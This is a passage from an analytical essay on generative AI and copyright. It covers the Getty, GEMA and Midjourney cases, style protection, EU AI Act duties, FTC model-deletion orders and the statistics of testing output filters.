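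With its remaining copyright argument, Getty tried to get round the problem that the training had happened abroad. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy", and an imported article can be one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that training Stable Diffusion in Britain would have infringed copyright, and that the model was therefore an infringing copy wherever Stability AI had made it. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty didn't say the model stored any of its photographs.

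Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025, but she accepted several of its steps. She agreed that an "article" can be intangible, so the model's weights could qualify, and that offering them for download counted as importing them when people in the UK downloaded them. According to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she also accepted that if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability AI knew or had reason to know it, partly because its staff had discussed how often Getty's watermarks appeared.

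The argument failed because she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes her as calling the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". It wasn't enough that Stability AI had copied photographs while making the model. Similarly, if a student photocopies a textbook without permission and then takes only notes in her own words to London, the photocopy may have infringed copyright, but the notes aren't an infringing copy.

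That is persuasive within limits, but the judge didn't need to consider evidence that particular photographs could be recovered from the weights, because Getty hadn't argued that the weights contained them.

Getty has appealed, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear its case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court doesn't appear to have given judgment by early December. If Getty wins, a developer could be liable for offering British users the weights of any model trained abroad on unlicensed pictures, at least if it had reason to know about the pictures. An order could stop further downloads, but it might not affect hosted services such as Midjourney, which artists have as much reason to dislike as Stable Diffusion. A company that keeps its weights on American servers doesn't obviously import them.

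The appeal can't revive the claim about training, which probably took place in the United States. Getty is suing Stability AI separately in California, where the company can rely on fair use, a broader defence than British law offers.

Getty won a small trade mark victory in London. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025) reports that some generated pictures had watermarks identical to those of iStock, a Getty subsidiary, but that the judge found only one infringing example of Getty's own watermark. The infringement was limited to early versions of Stable Diffusion, according to Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer can largely avoid the problem in a new model by leaving watermarked pictures out of the training data.

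### Memorised songs in Munich

A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court reached a very different conclusion about a language model. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that their weights contained copies, even though the words were stored only as numbers, because a user could make them perceptible again. OpenAI is appealing.

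The same court extended this reasoning to music in July 2026, when GEMA won a case against the song generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared memorisation to storing a picture as a JPEG or a recording as an MP3. Both formats discard some detail and store the rest as numbers, but a JPEG of a photograph is still a copy of it. The court found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying six songs for training, memorising them in the model, offering the model and producing imitations. It barred Suno from generating close imitations of the six songs without permission, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*.

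The Freelance says that the Suno judgment directly contradicts the one in Getty. The judges do think about weights differently, but they also had different facts. GEMA named particular songs and showed that the models could produce them. Getty claimed that a model was an infringing copy of photographs, without claiming that the model contained them. The Getty judgment doesn't settle whether an English judge with GEMA's evidence would still have found for the developer.

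To use the Munich reasoning against an image generator, an artist would need the same kind of evidence as GEMA. Orla Vennick would have to choose a particular work, such as her night ferry print, and get the model to produce it, or something that repeats its protectable elements, without supplying those elements in the prompt. If she uploaded the print or described every mast and window, a close result would prove little about what the weights contain. Ideally, she would also show that the print was in the training data and that the result came from it rather than from another painter's very similar harbour.

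That is harder than it was for song lyrics. Suppose that a model with no knowledge of a song could guess each next word correctly one time in five, which is generous. The chance that it would get 30 words right in a row is

0.2³⁰ ≈ 1 in 10²¹

so a verse that matches word for word can hardly be a coincidence. A picture has no words to count. Two artists may both put a ferry on the left and its reflection underneath, and a court has to decide whether the resemblance goes beyond what anyone might paint. As with tests of style, the most convincing comparison would be with a model that had never trained on Vennick's picture.

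She may also find that the model hasn't memorised it. Orrick suggested that a model might produce substantially similar pictures because of "overtraining" on specific images. Overtraining is much more likely for a film poster with thousands of copies online than for a print with four. Her style would be easier to reproduce than any one of her works, but style isn't what the Munich court protected.

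Under the Munich approach, a prompt filter would be inadequate for artists whose work a model has memorised, because the copy would remain in the weights even if nobody could prompt the model for it. Concept erasure would be a harder case, because several of the methods that Lu and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion appeared to hide a concept without removing it. A court might have to decide whether a work that ordinary users can no longer generate is still a copy, and then consider ordering that the model be changed or destroyed.

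In his opinion on Google's chatbot, Szpunar also suggested that the company could be liable for answers that infringe copyright. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* takes this as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. This kind of liability depends on the model's output, so a court could impose it without deciding what the weights contain, and a developer might avoid it with a good enough filter.

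### The studios against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. They complain that the service generates images of characters they own, including Bart Simpson and Darth Vader. Copyright law treats a sufficiently distinctive character more like a work than like a style, so the studios need to show a picture that is recognisably Vader, not a copy of a particular frame from *Star Wars*.

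The studios argue in their complaint that Midjourney already blocks violence and nudity, so it could block their characters too. They ask the court to stop the company from infringing, including by offering its image and video services without measures to prevent infringement. According to *Midjourney*, a Ukrainian report on the case (Сизов, 2026), the studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, says they want Midjourney to stop copying their films and television programmes, not to close its business.

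The comparison with violence is reasonable up to a point. Darth Vader is easier to define than violence, since he has one name and one costume, and the studios can supply a list of characters and reference pictures. The request also has some precedent, since OpenAI promised in October 2025 to block well-known characters from Sora's public feed. But filters for violence also fail, as OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT show. Midjourney would also have to block requests that describe a tall man in a black helmet and cape without naming Vader, and decide how to handle parody. Ensuring that no picture of Vader ever appears would be almost impossible, so an order to take effective measures would be easier to obey, though somebody would have to specify how effective those measures must be.

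Either order would suit a hosted service like Midjourney, although the model could still have learned Vader's helmet from its training data.

Some illustrators could use the same argument. Andersen's comic, *Sarah's Scribbles*, features a young woman with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt, and a court might well protect her as a character even though it wouldn't protect the drawing style. The argument probably wouldn't help Vennick, whose harbours have no people in them.

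Midjourney's main defence is that fair use allows it to train on pictures of copyrighted characters. It also accuses the studios of hypocrisy and wants information about their own use of AI. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered them to produce some of this information but considered Midjourney's broader requests irrelevant or protected by legal privilege, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The studios had to disclose any use of generative AI that led to pictures and videos for consumers. Midjourney objected in July that the order let the studios select documents that supported their claims of market harm and withhold those that would help its defence. It argues that if studios privately train storyboard models on unlicensed work, that would show such training is customary in the industry.

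Grant (2026), in *Midjourney strikes back*, describes the company as adamant on the point, while Singer has called its requests a fishing expedition. Such evidence would embarrass the studios and could weaken their case on fair use. Still, other companies' copying doesn't make Midjourney's lawful, and a storyboard used only internally doesn't compete with anything. Documents on market harm might be more useful to Midjourney, since the studios will have a harder time claiming that generated characters damage a licensing market if they can't show that such a market exists.

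Midjourney is also trying to remove the claim that it contributes to its users' infringement. It argued in July that the claim fails under a March 2026 US Supreme Court ruling, which limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copyright infringement. The studios reply that the ruling left room for claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in October. Even if it succeeds, the studios can still argue that Midjourney itself copies the characters, both in training and each time it generates an image of one. The ruling may matter more in Andersen's case, where Orrick had allowed the claims of induced infringement a year and a half earlier.

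The studios have obtained access to training data, which artists have been requesting from developers for years. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must hand over all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model, with the captions and other data. The data goes into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney has left nothing out, and the studios can question that person.

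This is a far better check than typing a name into the generator. With the training data, an expert can count the pictures of Darth Vader, see how often each was repeated and compare them with the model's output. The artists who relied on Stability AI's promise to honour opt-outs have never had a comparable check. Only the studios' side gets access to the data, and only for a lawsuit that few illustrators could afford. The experts could find Vennick's ferry if it is in version 8's training data, but they have no reason to look for it.

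### Names, looks and signatures

Even if every claimant won, a generator could lawfully keep making new pictures in an artist's style unless those pictures also copied something the law protects. Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt relied partly on this limit in October 2026, when they asked a court to dismiss a suit by EVOX Productions over about 104,000 photographs of cars. They argued that the generated pictures copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

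The artists in Andersen's case tried to protect their styles under state law by claiming that the companies had unjustly enriched themselves. They told Orrick that the heart of the claim was the generators' ability to "mimic Plaintiffs' artistic style". He replied that this wasn't in their complaint, which concerned the use of their works. He dismissed the claim because federal copyright law overrides state claims that merely protect works under another name, but he allowed the artists one more attempt. The claim is no longer part of the case. Artists face a dilemma because a claim about their works belongs under copyright, which doesn't cover style.

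Claims about names have done better. The artists allege that Midjourney's chief executive posted a list of about 4,700 artists on Discord, the chat platform where people used the generator, and promoted it as a guide to the styles the software could produce. Andersen, Ortiz, Rutkowski, Gerald Brom and Julia Kaye were all on it. They say customers would think the artists had approved of the product. Midjourney answered that the list wasn't false, since the artists didn't deny that its software recognised their work, and that the names came from Wikipedia and *Magic: The Gathering*.

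Orrick let the claim proceed, partly because the artists also say that Midjourney's public showcase displayed users' pictures with the artists' names. Few people probably looked at a list of 4,700 names and concluded that every artist on it had endorsed the product. The showcase may be better evidence, because a name beside a picture looks more like a credit. If the artists win, Midjourney might have to stop advertising with their names, but it wouldn't necessarily have to block prompts that include them, as DreamUp's blocked list was meant to do.

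The trade dress claim comes closest to protecting style. Trade dress is a product's distinctive appearance, such as the shape of a bottle, when customers take it as a sign of who made the product. The artists had to describe theirs. Rutkowski's was "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical painting style", and Kaye's was loosely inked black-and-white comics in three panels, each showing a small moment in her life. Midjourney objected that the descriptions were too broad. The US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that some were vague on their own, but found them sufficient together with example pictures and the allegations about the list and how CLIP works.

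This was a generous reading, and the claim will be harder to prove. Rutkowski's description would fit many other fantasy painters, and a court that gave him rights over all of it would be giving him control of a genre. The artists will also have to show that buyers are likely to be confused and that the features aren't merely functional. A few artists with a very recognisable look and a large public might manage this. Vennick would have to show that people associate harbours in brown ink and green wash with her, though most have never heard of her.

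American law forbids removing "copyright management information", such as a signature, watermark or credit, from a work to help someone infringe. The artists argued that training did this, because the generated pictures lacked the signatures that were on their original works. Orrick dismissed the claim for good because they hadn't alleged that any output was identical to one of their works. A new picture without Andersen's signature is a different work, so nobody has removed anything from it. He acknowledged that the law was unsettled, and a federal court in Texas has rejected the requirement of an identical copy. A 3D artist's similar claim against Meta failed in 2026, though the judge allowed another try, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

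The New Yorker cartoonists have the opposite complaint, since ChatGPT added their signatures to cartoons they hadn't drawn. The same American law also forbids false copyright information, but only if a company supplies it knowingly and intends to help infringement. That would be hard to prove if the model has simply learned to put a name in the corner of a cartoon. A trade mark claim wouldn't require proof of that intent, and Getty's success with the iStock watermarks suggests such a claim could work, at least for a cartoonist who has registered a signature or can show that the public knows it.

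## What the law could require of a model, and how it would be checked

An artist who wins in court still needs an order that the company can obey and somebody can check. A general rule written by a legislature needs to meet the same two conditions. The legislature could require developers to do any of five things.

| Duty | What the developer promises | Who could check | Once people have downloaded the weights |
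|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude listed works from training | The works weren't in the training data | Anyone with access to the data | Still true of that model, but users can fine-tune it on the works |
| Make the model unable to produce a style or person | Nothing a user does will produce it | Nobody completely, since a test can only find failures | Users can retrain the model or keep an older version |
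| Prevent such pictures in a service | They rarely or never reach users | Outsiders by sampling, the operator from its records | Users can run the model without the filters |
| Respond to complaints in time | An answer, and perhaps a remedy, by a set date | The person who complained | The developer can reply but can't change the copies |
| Withdraw the model | The developer stops supplying it | Anyone can see that it has gone, but private copies are hard to trace | The copies still work |

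Excluding works is the easiest promise to define. An inspector with a digital fingerprint of Orla Vennick's ferry print could search the training data for matches. The law would have to specify whether the duty covers only the files she listed or every copy, including the newspaper's. It would also have to require developers to keep records of their training data, because an inspector can't reliably tell from a model's weights which works it was trained on.

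A promise that a model cannot produce her style is probably false for any capable generator. A model that can draw harbours, brown ink and pale green wash can combine them, whether or not it was trained on her work. A law that literally required models to be unable to produce her style would outlaw nearly every general image generator.

For an open-weight model, any duty on the developer has to take effect before release. A regulator could require tests before the developer publishes the weights, but it can't recall copies from thousands of home computers.

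### Removing information and suppressing outputs

Proposals for a legal duty on models often assume that a developer can take something out of a model, which Bogen and colleagues argue confuses two aims. One is removal, which means that particular training data has no influence on the weights, and the other is suppression, which means that a certain kind of output is unlikely to appear. A developer can achieve either without the other.

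One of their examples is Spider-Man. As with Mickey Mouse, deleting every copyrighted picture of him might not be enough, because the model could learn his costume from Halloween photographs. To be safe, the developer could also delete comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue, but then the model would lose far more than Spider-Man, and nothing in the data determines where the deletion should stop.

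They also argue that retraining a model without the disputed work is not enough to settle a lawsuit. If a developer removes Vennick's ferry print and the new model still draws nearly the same ferry, her print may still have caused the resemblance, because the training data may include other copies of it or works based on it. A different ferry wouldn't be conclusive either, because training involves chance, and two models trained on identical data can respond quite differently to the same prompt. Comparing models is still useful, but a convincing comparison would need several training runs and many pictures.

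A defender of erasure could accept all of this and reply that the law seldom requires perfection. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when people asked Google to remove search results about them, the company had to hide the links from users in the EU, or at least seriously discourage those users from reaching them. Google didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Similar suppression in an image generator would give an artist much of what she wants if her complaint is that thousands of people type her name in prompts.

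The defender could add that, legally, what a model contains may depend on what people can get out of it. The Munich court held that a language model contained song lyrics because users could get it to output them. If nobody could recover a work by any realistic means, a court might reasonably find that the model no longer contains it.

Bogen and colleagues concede much of this. They think suppression is often what people care about, and that regulators should ask whether a company took reasonable steps, even if some outputs still resemble what it tried to suppress. The remaining disagreement is largely about what developers may claim. The reply works well for a hosted service but is much weaker for an open-weight model, since erased styles often return after further training and one person can share the result with everyone else. The reply also offers nothing to an artist who objected to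 the training itself.

### What the European code requires

The EU already has mild versions of the duties on outputs and complaints in the copyright chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full. Under Measure 1.4, signatories promise to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can warn users in the documentation instead of forbidding those uses in their terms, but they must still provide the safeguards.

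According to the law firm Slaughter and May, an earlier draft called for reasonable efforts to keep a model from memorising protected works to the point where it repeatedly produced infringing copies. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, points out that the final version no longer has a model-level measure on memorisation. A company can therefore argue that a good filter is enough, even if the model's weights still contain the work.

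Measure 1.4 would cover a near copy of Vennick's ferry but not a new harbour in her style. Measure 1.5 lets her complain to signatories, who must name a contact and act on complaints "within a reasonable time", unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or they have already answered an identical one from the same person. The measure doesn't set a deadline in days, whereas American platforms have 48 hours to remove an intimate picture. It also doesn't specify a remedy. If Vennick complained that a crawler had ignored her robots.txt file, the company could apologise, correct the crawler and keep offering the model it had trained on her pictures.

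The code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers to have a copyright policy, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that requirement since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it can ask a provider to comply, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information, and it must take promises made under the code into account when it sets a fine.

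Artists shouldn't expect too much from these powers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's AI Office as seriously short of resources for its task, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office has already sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers, and copyright was one of the subjects, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act* says the office also has a public complaint tool and a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. The confidential channel may be more useful to artists than the complaint tool, because an employee can know whether a company filtered out the works on an opt-out list.

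The Act also requires providers to publish a summary of their training content. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, hopes creators will be able to use these summaries to check whether companies honoured their opt-outs. A summary might show that a developer used a particular dataset, but it is unlikely to list individual pictures. To find out whether the ferry picture was used, Vennick would need a searchable index of the training pictures or an inspector with access to them.

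Some image generators may not be covered at all. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a text-to-image model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. The first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU-hours to train. If each chip managed 100 trillion calculations a second, a plausible speed for the time, the total would be

150,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁴ = 5.4 × 10²²

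or about half the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, and the largest current generators are more likely to exceed it. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 before the Commission can enforce the rules against them, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025).

People who make add-ons are almost certainly outside these rules. Slaughter and May explain that someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Ogbogu Kalu needed only two and a half hours on a rented computer to imitate Hollie Mengert's style.

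### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has gone further than the EU by ordering companies to destroy models, though its cases concerned personal data, not art. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had switched on face recognition for most users after telling them it would be optional, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' photos.

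The order covered models developed "in whole or in part" from the users' biometric information, according to the law firm Weil. Under that wording, the regulator doesn't have to work out how much each photograph contributed, which nobody can do reliably. But if a regulator applied it to an image generator, a single wrongly obtained picture could lead to the deletion of a model trained on two billion. Locke Lord (2024), another law firm, describes similar orders against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the location-data company X-Mode Social and the antivirus company Avast. Those companies had also built their tools on particular collections of customer data, so destroying the whole tool was easier to justify.

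An artist might be able to use this approach if a developer broke a public promise. A company that advertised an opt-out and then trained on the listed works could have deceived the artists who relied on it. There is no evidence that Stability AI did so, and the FTC would need the training data to find out.

Deletion is also hard to verify. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photographs to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, without telling them. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photographs, and told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted the models trained on them. The FTC's settlement bound OkCupid and its parent company, not Clarifai. After twelve years, it isn't known whether other companies have versions of the models. According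 to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, Everalbum had to report on its compliance, and the FTC agreed to make the report public. This is better than a private letter, though the company still writes the report itself.

In Europe, data protection law may also lead to the deletion of a model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, thinks that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights (*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, 2024). A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract that data, either directly from the weights or by prompting, using any means they could reasonably be expected to try. Otherwise, data protection law still applies to the model.

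The regulators expect a model that anyone can use to withstand more than one that only a company's employees can use, so the test should be harder for open-weight models to pass. They also say a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice can't be anonymous. The same reasoning should apply to an add-on trained to reproduce an actress's face.

A regulator that finds unlawful training can order a company to delete part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself. The order has to be proportionate, and retraining may be enough. A company that takes over someone else's model is expected to check whether the developer broke the law, which could matter to whoever buys Sora. The guidance might help Vennick with photographs of her face, but a regulator is unlikely to treat her style of brown ink and green wash as personal data.

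### Three hundred prompts and no imitation

Suppose the law requires a hosted service to prevent imitations of Vennick's style. An inspector tries 300 prompts and finds no imitation. If the prompts are a random sample of the requests that people make, the same calculation as for Van Gogh's erased style gives an upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

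or about 1 percent. For 10 million similar requests, the limit is

10,000,000 × 0.0099 = 99,000

imitations. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 99,000. To bring the limit down to 100, the inspector would need about 300,000 prompts without a failure. If the duty were that no imitation may ever appear, no number of prompts would be enough, so the law would have to specify an acceptable rate or require reasonable efforts instead.

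Software can run 300,000 prompts fairly cheaply. It is harder to choose the right ones. Imagine that 97 percent of the people who want Vennick's style type her name, and the service blocks all of them. The other 3 percent describe her style or upload a print, and 30 percent of those attempts succeed. Among 10 million requests, that makes

10,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.3 = 90,000

imitations. An inspector who only types her name would find none of them, even with a million prompts.

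The inspector should therefore draw the prompts from real requests, which only the operator has. The operator shouldn't know in advance which prompts the inspector will use, or it could adjust the filter to pass. Deliberate attempts to get around the filter need a separate test, because they are rare in ordinary use but may do much of the damage if people share the results. Passing such a test is evidence only that the filter resists the attacks the testers tried, as the EDPB warns about personal data.

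The choice of judge can matter just as much. If the judge recognises a share s of the imitations, the limit becomes roughly

0.0099 ÷ s

A judge who spots half of the imitations raises the limit to 2 percent, or about 200,000 pictures. The benchmark software that Kumar and colleagues replaced caught at most 6 percent of imitations on newer models. If a judge caught only that many, the limit would be about 17 percent, or 1.7 million pictures, and the service would still have passed with no failures.

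A judge can also mistake other harbour pictures for imitations of Vennick's. If a judge made this mistake with 2 percent of them, a service that never imitated Vennick would have only a 0.2 percent chance of getting through 300 prompts without a false accusation, and the company could fail the check as a result.

A fairer test would use several judges who know her work and aren't told where each picture came from. The inspector would mix the generated pictures with harbour scenes by other ink painters, and count the service as imitating her only if the judges attributed its pictures to her more often than they attributed the other painters' pictures to her, by a margin everyone had agreed on beforehand. Repeating this for thousands of artists would be expensive. Checking for one particular print or face would be much cheaper, because people agree far more readily about those.

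### Should the law protect style at all?

Such a test would be useful only if the law gave Vennick a right to her style, which it generally doesn't. Many artists told the U.S. Copyright Office that it should. They argued that the law could tolerate imitation when it took a person time and effort, but that a generator can produce almost unlimited imitations from a short prompt. One anonymous artist reported that in November 2023 the top Google result for Kelly McKernan was an AI-generated imitation, and wrote that artists in that position are competing with "a distorted version of themselves."

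The Office agreed that there should be remedies for this kind of harm, but it didn't recommend a right over style. It thought a style would be hard to define apart from particular works, and it also saw policy reasons against treating style like property. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that later artists need to be free to build on existing styles.

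The fear of restricting human artists is well founded. Vennick presumably learned from other painters, and a painter who has never heard of her may also use brown ink and green wash. If style were property, either could be threatened with a lawsuit. Film studios might benefit most, because they can afford more lawyers than an illustrator can and could claim a house style that hundreds of employees had developed.

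Lawyers don't entirely agree that copyright excludes style. The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson and others told the Office that a style people can identify only by looking at several works together is far too abstract to protect. Benjamin Sobel, whose article the Office cites, argues that courts sometimes protect some of what people call style. The Office noted that training a model on an artist's works to imitate her might support an infringement claim, even if the style alone couldn't.

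In 2023, the software company Adobe proposed a compromise: a law that would let artists sue people who intentionally used AI to imitate their personal style for commercial gain. The law would not cover imitations made by hand, but many artists now use AI for part of their work, which blurs that distinction. Courts would also still have to decide what an artist's style is. People who make imitations for fun would be exempt, although free pictures can bury an artist's real work in search results just as paid ones can, which was Greg Rutkowski's complaint.

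The Office preferred to rely on existing laws against passing off and unfair competition, and the FTC told the Office that imitating a creator's style might sometimes be an unfair or deceptive practice. These laws work best when buyers are misled, so they work badly when buyers know a picture came from a generator and choose it because it is cheap. The Office said it might reconsider if existing protections proved inadequate.

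The artists have the better argument about harm, because a generator can flood a market in a way that an imitator who needs a week for each picture can't. But a legislature would still have to decide what to prohibit, and nobody has found a definition of style that would protect Vennick without threatening other ink painters. A narrower rule could forbid companies to use a living artist's name, without her consent, to promote a generator or to label pictures she didn't make. An inspector could check for a name much more easily than for a style. But the rule wouldn't help Vennick if a café owner asked a generator for a harbour in brown ink and green wash and hung the result instead of buying one of her prints.
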